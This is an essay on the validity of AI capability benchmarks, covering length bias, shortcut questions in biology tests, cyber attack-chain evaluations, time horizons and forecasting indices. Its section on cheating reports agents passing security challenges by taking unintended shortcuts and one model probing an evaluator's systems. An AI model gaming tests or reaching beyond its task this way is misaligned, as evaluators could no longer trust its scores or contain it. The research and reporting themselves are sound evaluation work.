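Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length term is +0.6 and the instruction term is zero. The predicted win rate is logistic(0.2), or 55 percent. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.4), or 40 percent. The model appears better than the baseline only because its answers are longer.

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. The table shows the results for five of them.

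| Model | Raw win rate, concise → detailed (%) | Change | Length-controlled, concise → detailed (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline model) | 22.9 → 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 → 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 → 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 → 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 → 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 → 22.0 | 6.2 |

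The adjustment works very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For the other three models, the change in percentage points is about as large as it was before the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues report that sensitivity to these prompts fell from 25 to 10 percent, but they measure it relative to the win rate, which the adjustment raised for all three. Some of the remaining change may be legitimate, because a model asked for more detail may include more useful information. But if good answers are longer because they are more complete, removing the effect of length also removes credit for part of their quality.

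Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is encouraging but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Human voters also show some of this bias. When LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) similarly adjusted Chatbot Arena itself for length and formatting, the rankings changed. Agreement with the unadjusted votes is therefore an imperfect test of whether a score has set style aside.

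A regression can also go wrong when a model's answers are nearly all long or nearly all short. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the adjustment needs both long and short answers from every model and that AlpacaEval does not check for them. Dubois and colleagues showed how a developer could exploit this. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7 percent, but the adjusted rate was 25.9 percent because the regression attributed the losses to length. Penalizing large length effects brought the adjusted rate down to 12.2 percent.

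Simpler corrections have their own drawbacks. Averaging separate win rates for longer and shorter answers was far more vulnerable to this trick, which raised the score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 under the penalised regression. Dividing the win rate by a function of length limited the rise to 3.6 points but left the score more sensitive to prompts for brevity or detail. Matching answers by length avoids the need for a formula. *reWordBench* (2025) compared only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, which left between 100 and 250 pairs. With that few pairs, a win rate has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so one of the three results, 52 percent, is indistinguishable from a tie.

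Adjusting a score for one cue leaves the other cues uncorrected. Arena, which has also adjusted its ratings for the sentiment of answers, cautions that unobserved factors may remain and that positive answers may tend to be better ones. This risk grows once developers know the formula. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved a model's length-controlled win rate between 23 and 29 percent by changing the length it was told to aim for. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reached 86.5 percent with one fixed reply that had nothing to do with the instructions. Developers can also optimise for a published slice. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private, and an evaluator can compare scores on the public and private parts to see whether this has started to happen.

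### Testing the sub-metric itself

A good sub-metric should change when the target capability changes and stay the same when only the easy mechanism does. The most convincing test is to alter each separately. The verbosity prompts for AlpacaEval alter the easy mechanism, and the adjusted win rate passes this test for only some models.

The in-context learning score that excludes copyable tokens does better, because it did not fall when Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying during training. The score also rose alongside few-shot accuracy in the ordinary model, but this is weaker evidence, because many abilities improve during training and any of them could have raised the score. A stricter test would compare models that differ in the target capability and little else.

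The sub-metric must give a different result from dropping the same number of random items. In the 400-question example, Model 1 scores 20 percent on the target slice but would score about 65.5 percent on a random set of 140 questions, so the slice clearly selects harder questions. The gain on the slice is less distinctive. If the models disagree on 22 questions in the target slice and 39 in the easy slice, about one random set in eight would show a gain of 10 points or more. The evaluator could report that the score on the target slice is much lower, but not that the model improved unusually fast there.

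Balepur and colleagues used this control in the *BenchMarker* audit. When they removed questions with two or more writing errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first among ten models and GPT-5 dropped to second. When they removed the same number of questions at random, GPT-5 stayed first. The rank correlation with the full test was 0.927 after the targeted removal and 0.986 after the random one, a larger difference than chance would explain. Şahin and colleagues applied the same idea to training by masking an equal number of random tokens.

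Psychologists also check whether a test correlates more strongly with tests of the same ability than with tests of different ones. This is harder with language models, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns (2026) finds in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the main capability researchers extract from many benchmark scores using standard statistical methods is often little more than a proxy for model size. A new sub-metric may therefore correlate strongly with a respected benchmark just because both track size. Kearns proposes a statistical model that represents size and capabilities separately, and it predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws. A simpler precaution is to check whether the correlation holds among language models of similar size.

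Finally, an evaluator should read some of the wrong answers in the target slice. Bean and colleagues treat the pattern of errors as evidence about validity. If Model 2 fails most of its 98 missed questions because it cannot connect two passages, the slice is probably measuring what its designers intended. If it found both facts but lost the point for writing a date in the wrong format, an irrelevant formatting requirement is still affecting the score, even though the slice excludes the easy mechanism.

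## What do dangerous-capability tests show when their scores are broken down?

Developers and government institutes use dangerous-capability tests to judge whether a model could substantially help someone carry out a serious attack, for example with a biological weapon or on a computer network. If it could, the developer may have to strengthen its safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model. Misreading a score on these tests can therefore lead to the wrong safeguards, while on most benchmarks it gives a wrong idea of which model is better.

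In dangerous-capability tests, false progress can cause a false alarm. An easy mechanism raises the score, and the developer restricts a model that biologists and security engineers could have used safely. The developer can also be falsely reassured by a missed change, when the total stays flat even though the model has learned to do the one step that used to stop attackers. This is especially serious for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

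Some developers have strengthened safeguards before their tests were conclusive. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic, which did so for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. Under such a policy, low scores matter most because the developer relies on them to rule out a danger.

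### Knowledge questions in biology

WMDP-Bio is a set of 1,273 four-option questions about biological facts that are related to threats but harmless in themselves. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about sensitive biology, and used WMDP-Bio to test whether the models trained on the filtered text lacked that knowledge. However, a model can score 46 percent without using any knowledge of biology by always choosing the longest option, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

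To find the affected questions, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models only the answer options. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67 percent of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38 percent and OLMo 2 32B 50.12 percent. Memorization is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, because its training data reportedly end in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. O'Brien and colleagues dropped only the questions that all three models got right. This removed 405 and left 868, which they call the robust set.

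If the three models' successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 179 questions, so they probably respond to many of the same cues. On the 868 remaining questions, their accuracy when shown only the answer options works out to 34, 29 and 27 percent, close to guessing. Part of that fall is automatic, because questions were removed based on these same models' answers.

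| Training text | All 1,273 questions (%) | 405 dropped questions (%) | 868 robust questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weaker filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Stronger filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

In the last row, the two slices give a weighted average of 39.3 percent instead of the listed 39.9 percent, so one of the published figures must be off by the equivalent of about eight questions.

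After correction for guessing, the unfiltered model scores 37 percent on the full test but only 24 percent on the robust set. Using the full-test score as a measure of knowledge might therefore overestimate it by about half. But some of the difference may reflect real knowledge, because a rule like this also drops easy but valid questions.

The experiment's main conclusion holds on both the full test and the robust set. With the weaker filter, the model answered 148 fewer questions correctly than the unfiltered one. The dropped questions account for 67 of those, or 45 percent of the gap, although they make up only 32 percent of the test. On the robust set, the score still fell by 9.3 points, about four times the standard error. However, the stronger filter looks better on the full test and the weaker one looks better on the robust set, though both differences are small enough to be due to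 chance.

O'Brien and colleagues also built a version of the test without visible options. The prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length. They removed 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "all of the above", leaving 1,076. On this version the filtered models scored no better than chance.

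The question format also affected the comparison with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous topics. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the robust multiple-choice questions but slightly worse on the version without answer options. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by altering their internal states, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but scores without answer options did not. They suspect that the attack made the models better at multiple choice in general rather than restoring the missing knowledge.

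Removing the answer options can make a test miss some knowledge, because a model may recognise an answer to which it would not assign a high probability without seeing the options. The filtered models still got about 34 percent on the robust multiple-choice questions, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Either some of those questions still contain shortcuts, or the models kept some knowledge that the format without options fails to detect. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid false reassurance should assume the models kept some knowledge until someone has ruled that out.

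### From answering questions to laboratory work

Even a perfect set of questions would measure only knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

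The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with language models completed them (5.2 percent), as did five without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with both a large reduction in the completion rate and more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which makes it weak evidence that the models made no difference.

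A more detailed breakdown favours the models. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models was ahead on 21 of them. Depending on the task, they estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability that the models helped people get further. The count of 21 overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task carries over. After the trial, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks and estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so even this analysis does not rule out that the models lower the success rate.

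The benefit differed between tasks. Of the people with language models, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a task that depended on exact genetic sequences, the models often gave wrong details. People who used them ordered their first materials sooner but ordered the right ones about as often as the control group. Novices may be unable to recognise the models' errors, which would help explain why models that outperformed experts on written biology tests made so little visible difference in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

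The trial used the best models available in June 2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. All of these models are now several generations old. The trial gives a baseline for mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues advise against using it as a worst-case estimate.

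### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Cyber evaluations also combine abilities that can improve separately. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then work out how to exploit it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the company described a leap in both skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each and found a clear advance only in exploitation.

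Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models looked nearly equal at first, partly because scores on many of the tests were close to the maximum and partly because some results came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. The gap showed up on newer benchmarks, where scores were further from the maximum.

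These benchmarks mostly test exploitation. The index would therefore have jumped even if the model had become no better at finding flaws, so the jump did not show that "cyber capability" as a whole had improved. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which models still had room to improve, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had recorded. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May.

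That increase could come from a better model or from more searching. Anthropic's programme for these organisations included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a program that people and AI tools had already checked very thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and made four false reports. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools were already good. I would be cautious about applying that conclusion to ordinary software, since a thoroughly checked program may have few flaws left for any tool to find.

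Giving old and new models the same code and the same budget would settle the question more directly. Until someone does, it is reasonable to accept Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, but that its practical advantage over earlier models probably comes from making fewer false reports and better judging which flaws are serious.

### Averages and chains of required steps

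A real attack needs both of these skills and many others, one after another. Suppose a task has five required steps, and a model succeeds 95 percent of the time on four of them and 5 percent of the time on the fifth. Its average is 0.77. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is

0.95⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.041

or about 4 percent. The table shows how differently the average and the whole chain respond to changes.

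| Success rates on the five steps | Average | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.95, one at 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Four at 0.99, one at 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Four at 0.95, one at 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| All five at 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Raising the chance of passing the hard step from 0.05 to 0.50 adds nine points to the average but makes completing the whole chain ten times as likely. Even if the steps are not independent, the chance of completing the chain in a single attempt cannot exceed the chance of passing its hardest step. But a model with a 4 percent chance of completing the chain on each attempt would have about a 34 percent chance of completing it at least once in ten independent attempts.

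The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a test of this kind called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each one reached. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Those three attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed across the ten attempts, so the other seven averaged about 18.

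Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Two equally good models would produce a gap as large as three successes to none about one time in five. The step counts show progress that ten pass-or-fail results are too few to measure, and the full runs show whether that progress amounts to a complete attack. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

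A test can also fail to measure its intended skill when the model gets stuck on another step. AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, tests attacks on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about the model's ability to attack industrial systems. Epoch AI notes that AISI has also reported that the version of the model released in April completed 3 of 10 runs.

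When a model fails a step in a test, evaluators can give it the correct result and let it try the next step. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes testing four models this way on ten practice machines. None of the models took over any of the machines, but their average completion rates for the intermediate steps ranged from 41 to 54 percent. Meta did not publish which steps the models failed. An average of 50 percent could mean that a model passes every step half the time, or that it always passes half of the steps and never the rest. In the second case, a person who could do the missing steps could rely on the model for the others.

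### When someone else supplies the missing step

A model's low chance of completing the chain alone is reassuring only if the model works alone. The model with four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 could be used by a person who succeeds 90 percent of the time on the hard step but only 30 percent of the time on each of the others. Alone, this person completes the chain 0.7 percent of the time. If the model does the other four steps, the rate rises to 73 percent. An expert who succeeds 90 percent of the time on every step would go from 59 to 73 percent with the same help. How much danger the model adds therefore depends heavily on who uses it.

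This calculation assumes that people can tell which of the model's results to trust, which novices may be unable to do. Tools can also fill gaps in a model's knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about knowledge that was missing from their training. The researchers point out that if such information is easy to search for, a person could also find it without the model. Evaluating a model with helpers or tools therefore requires a comparison with the same people and tools without the model, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

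### Scores with and without cheating

Agents sometimes pass a test by getting hold of the answer instead of doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an unintended shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI examined for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so evaluators cannot rely on asking them.

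In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 security challenges to measure how cheating affected their scores. They checked every run for cheating with a language model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers. They report a pass rate, which counts every success, and a solve rate, which counts only successes without signs of cheating. With no instruction about cheating, the average pass rate was 41.5 percent and the average solve rate was 26.1 percent. They then repeated the test with an instruction to solve the challenges legitimately.

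| Model | Passes, no instruction | Clean passes, no instruction | Clean passes, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Three models tie at 19 passes, although their clean passes range from 8 to 15. Claude Opus 4.8's eight clean passes understate what it could solve, since it solved 20 challenges without cheating once it had the instruction. A model that looks up an answer may also have been able to work it out, and some runs marked as cheating may have succeeded by legitimate means as well. Across the 21 models with valid results in both conditions, clean passes rose from 27 to 36 percent with the instruction. Each model had only one run per challenge in each condition, so the changes for individual models are uncertain, but the overall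 rise is substantial.

In a dangerous-capability test, counting cheated passes as successes can overstate the danger, and counting them as failures can understate it. Evaluators should therefore repeat those tasks with the shortcut removed. Telling models not to use it is not enough, since Kouremetis and colleagues still found cheated passes in eight models under a stricter warning of automatic failure.

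Kouremetis and colleagues found that cheating tainted 37.1 percent of passes in runs where nobody had told the models that looking up solutions was forbidden. The figure measures how much cheating inflated the score, but it is poor evidence that the models were dishonest. Earlier reviews found much less cheating on the same benchmark. Kouremetis and colleagues cite one by evaluators at the US standards institute NIST, which found cheating in about 0.3 percent of logs. They attribute the difference partly to their broader definition of cheating and partly to having counted failed attempts. NIST had human reviewers confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported, but acknowledges that its tool may have missed others.

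The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures the tendency to cheat separately from capability. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. The rates for 20 models range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty is large. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1 percent, for which *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The average also does not show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model would score 4 percent if it cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in 4 percent of runs in every scenario.

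Evaluators cannot use such a rate to correct a score on another test, because cheating depends strongly on the task and the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat on 30 percent of the security challenges without an instruction and on 4 percent under the strict warning. On an early version of a programming test called MirrorCode, it tried to cheat in about 80 percent of runs, according to figures from the evaluator METR in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Evaluators therefore have to examine the runs behind each score. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, which takes time. It also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

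Some cheating is evidence of a dangerous capability. In one AISI test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service and set off a security alert. Evaluators should exclude this shortcut from the test score but include it in the risk assessment, because it is evidence of what the model might do to a computer network.

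### Thresholds on sub-metrics

Meta's policy defines its cyber thresholds by outcomes. One is the fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. The other is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical, previously unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them. A high average score would not meet either definition, because the first requires a complete chain of attack steps and the second requires both finding and exploiting flaws.

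Meta's report on its Code World Model gives results for parts of such a chain. The model took over none of the ten practice machines. Given ten attempts at each, it solved 10 of 40 security challenges and 1 of 12 exploitation tasks. Meta concluded that the risk was "moderate", largely because three other open models did about as well or better. It acknowledged that it had not tested the model in a realistic corporate network. Meta also did not state what cybersecurity score would have changed its conclusion.

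A threshold written on sub-metrics could make that link explicit:

1. Before testing, list the steps that the harmful outcome requires, and remove those that the kind of user in question could already do or pay someone to do.
2. Score each remaining step separately, on tasks where known easy mechanisms do not work, and supply the results of earlier steps where necessary.
3. Require stronger safeguards if the model might succeed on every remaining step more than, say, 20 percent of the time, or if it completes the whole chain even once without cheating.

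The word "might" puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a model fails a step in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The developer would need 14 failures in a row to show a rate below 20 percent, and 59 to show one below 5 percent. For the five-step model described earlier, this rule would require no extra safeguards against a novice working alone, provided the developer had tested the hard step often enough. The rule would require extra safeguards if the likely users included people who can do that step themselves.

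Such a rule can clear a model by luck, because a single failed step is enough and every additional step adds another chance of error. If there are ten steps and the model's true success rate on each is exactly 20 percent, the chance of wrongly clearing it on at least one step can be as high as 40 percent. Raising the confidence level for each step to 99.5 percent reduces this to about 5 percent, but then the model must fail a step 24 times in a row to be cleared. The list of steps may also be wrong, since a capable model could find a route that nobody anticipated. To guard against that, the rule should keep complete runs alongside the separate scores.

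Outcome thresholds are simpler and closer to the harm itself, but they may not give a warning until the model can already cause it. In the laboratory trial, a threshold based on completion would have given no warning, because 5.2 percent of people using language models finished, compared with 6.6 percent of those without them. The results for individual steps were too uncertain to prove a danger, but they would have justified a larger trial with newer models.

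## How far can a forecast rest on one index?

A developer who sets a capability threshold also wants to know when a future model will probably cross it. Many forecasters combine benchmark results into one index and extend its trend, which Epoch AI itself calls a naive forecast. Because the index summarizes scores that are themselves summaries, an easy mechanism that dominates those scores can dominate the index too. Forecasters still have good reasons to use an index.

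### Why one number captures so much

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. When Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) looked for the pattern behind such correlations in the scores of 77 open models from 21 families. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the combination that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first three components explained about 97 percent of the variance. The first was roughly an average of all the scores, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

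The researchers then used these components to fit S-shaped curves to performance on harder tasks, including some that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. According to Kearns, these curves predicted performance better than curves based on training compute or model size. Estimates of a few broad abilities from cheap tests can therefore predict results on other tests well.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) goes further and gives each model a single number. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks, most of which any given model has not taken. In simplified form, the method assumes that

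expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Epoch AI's index gives each model one capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Models tested on several of the same benchmarks link the benchmarks' scales. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the index has no maximum, it can keep rising after scores on older benchmarks reach their ceilings.

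Combining tests also reduces noise. If each of 16 benchmarks had an independent random error of 4 points, their average would have an error of 1 point. This is a large advantage over any single test for questions about the general pace of progress.

### What the correlations leave out

Epoch AI's earlier *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed 39 benchmarks and found that one dimension fitted the scores very well. It named the main remaining pattern "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Studies disagree about the number of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one that found three, another that found one, and Epoch AI's, which found two. It attributes the disagreement partly to changes in which models researchers compare.

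The correlation between two benchmarks depends on the mix of models tested, because almost every ability improves over time. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations, since models released years apart differ on nearly any task. Suppose average scores on two tests rise from 20 to 40, 60 and 80 over four years. Within each year, models vary around the average with a standard deviation of 5 points, and their results on the two tests are unrelated. The correlation across all four years is still 0.95. This doesn't show that both tests measure the same thing, because a model's score on one doesn't help predict how it compares with other models from the same year on the other.

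Two abilities that were strongly correlated in past data may not keep improving together. Developers can change their training methods, and a specialised model can break the pattern immediately. Epoch AI acknowledges that such a model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field. A dangerous-capability forecast based only on ECI could therefore miss the kind of model evaluators most want to catch.

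A model can have a high index and still fall short of a particular practical standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### A plateau made of two trends

A forecast can go wrong even with perfectly accurate data. An invented index shows how, using the same mix of easy and target items as the earlier three-model test.

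| Year | Easy slice (weight 0.8) | Target slice (weight 0.2) | Index | Gain in index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.40 | – |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.06 |

The target capability has doubled every year, but its last doubling added only 0.008 to the index, which seems to be levelling off. If the index's gains kept halving, it would never pass 0.84. A forecaster who extrapolates from the index will expect little change just as the target capability is becoming useful.

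The share of variance explained would not reveal the problem. The easy slice accounts for 98 percent of the combined variance of the two unscaled scores, because the target score has so far moved only from 0.01 to 0.08. An ability that all existing models lack adds little to the variation between them, even if it later becomes important.

The opposite error occurs when the easy slice is rising steeply and the target capability isn't improving. If the easy score goes from 0.10 to 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65 while the target score stays at 0.02, the index climbs from 0.08 to 0.52. Extending the index's trend would predict rapid progress on the target capability, which hasn't improved.

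The ECI's method offers partial protection. If the target items formed a separate benchmark, the method could give it a high difficulty and still count gains on it after the easy benchmark had saturated. It can't do this when a single benchmark score combines both kinds of item, or when no benchmark covers the target capability.

### Measuring progress in human working time

METR measures tasks by how many hours they take a skilled person, rather than in abstract index points. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

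METR pays experts to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is

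h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is about 71 minutes. Neither the 12 hours nor the 71 minutes is how long the model can work unattended, because when models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

Tasks of the same length are often not equally hard for a model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Factors other than length evidently determine many outcomes.

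#### Which tasks supply the horizon

The kind of task changes with its length. Of the roughly 230 tasks METR used in early 2026, 66 were very short software tasks from a set called SWAA. These help to estimate the horizons of early models, which were measured in seconds, but have almost no effect on the estimates for recent models. Another 157 came from HCAST, a set of longer software tasks, and five came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. A rising horizon can therefore reflect better specialist knowledge as well as a better ability to sustain long work.

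METR's original task set had very few tasks at some lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that only 14 of the tasks fell in that range. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, but reweighting cannot add variety that the set lacks.

METR's (2026) analysis of modelling choices shows how much a few tasks, or a different treatment of the data, can change the estimates. The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time.

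| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Perfect scores assumed on every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Estimated correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because better results on short tasks shorten the 50 percent horizon. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, so the best-fitting curve falls slowly as tasks get longer. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length, while the 80 percent horizon nearly doubles. A change in reliability on short tasks can therefore look like a change in the ability to do long ones.

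Excluding public tasks lowered the horizon mainly because Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on several public RE-Bench problems. The success rate on one of them rose from zero to 100 percent. METR found no sign that the model had memorised the problems and thinks it may simply be good at optimisation. If so, a real improvement on one kind of work added several hours to a figure that many people read as a measure of general ability.

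The uncertainty was large even before anyone changed the method. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cheating can widen the uncertainty further, as METR (2026) found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### Other domains and longer tasks

Time horizons vary far more between domains than between successive models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. According to a later list of caveats by one of the original researchers (METR, 2026), horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio still held, a model with a 12-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for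 visual computer use.

METR's agents also work over many steps, using tools and generating text. Their time horizons therefore don't measure how well a model can work without writing out its reasoning, which needs a separate test.

The same researcher argues that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even a twofold error in one model's horizon has little effect on a slope estimated over several years. This is a good argument for the long-run average but a weaker one for a recent acceleration, because most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured lengths, and a systematic error in those estimates would distort the most recent part of the trend.

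Small differences in the slope also greatly affect a forecast. Going from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a month of work, takes 3.4 doublings. That is just over a year if each doubling takes four months, and about two years if each takes seven. Assumptions about whether the doublings will speed up matter even more. METR notes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing the parameter for this speed-up can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

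By May 2026 the tests were too short for the best models. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but when models designed evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend fitted to tasks that software can grade may therefore be a poor guide to work that depends on judgement.

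### A doubled pace on well-specified tasks

The same limit applies to the most detailed outside study of a developer's recent progress, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

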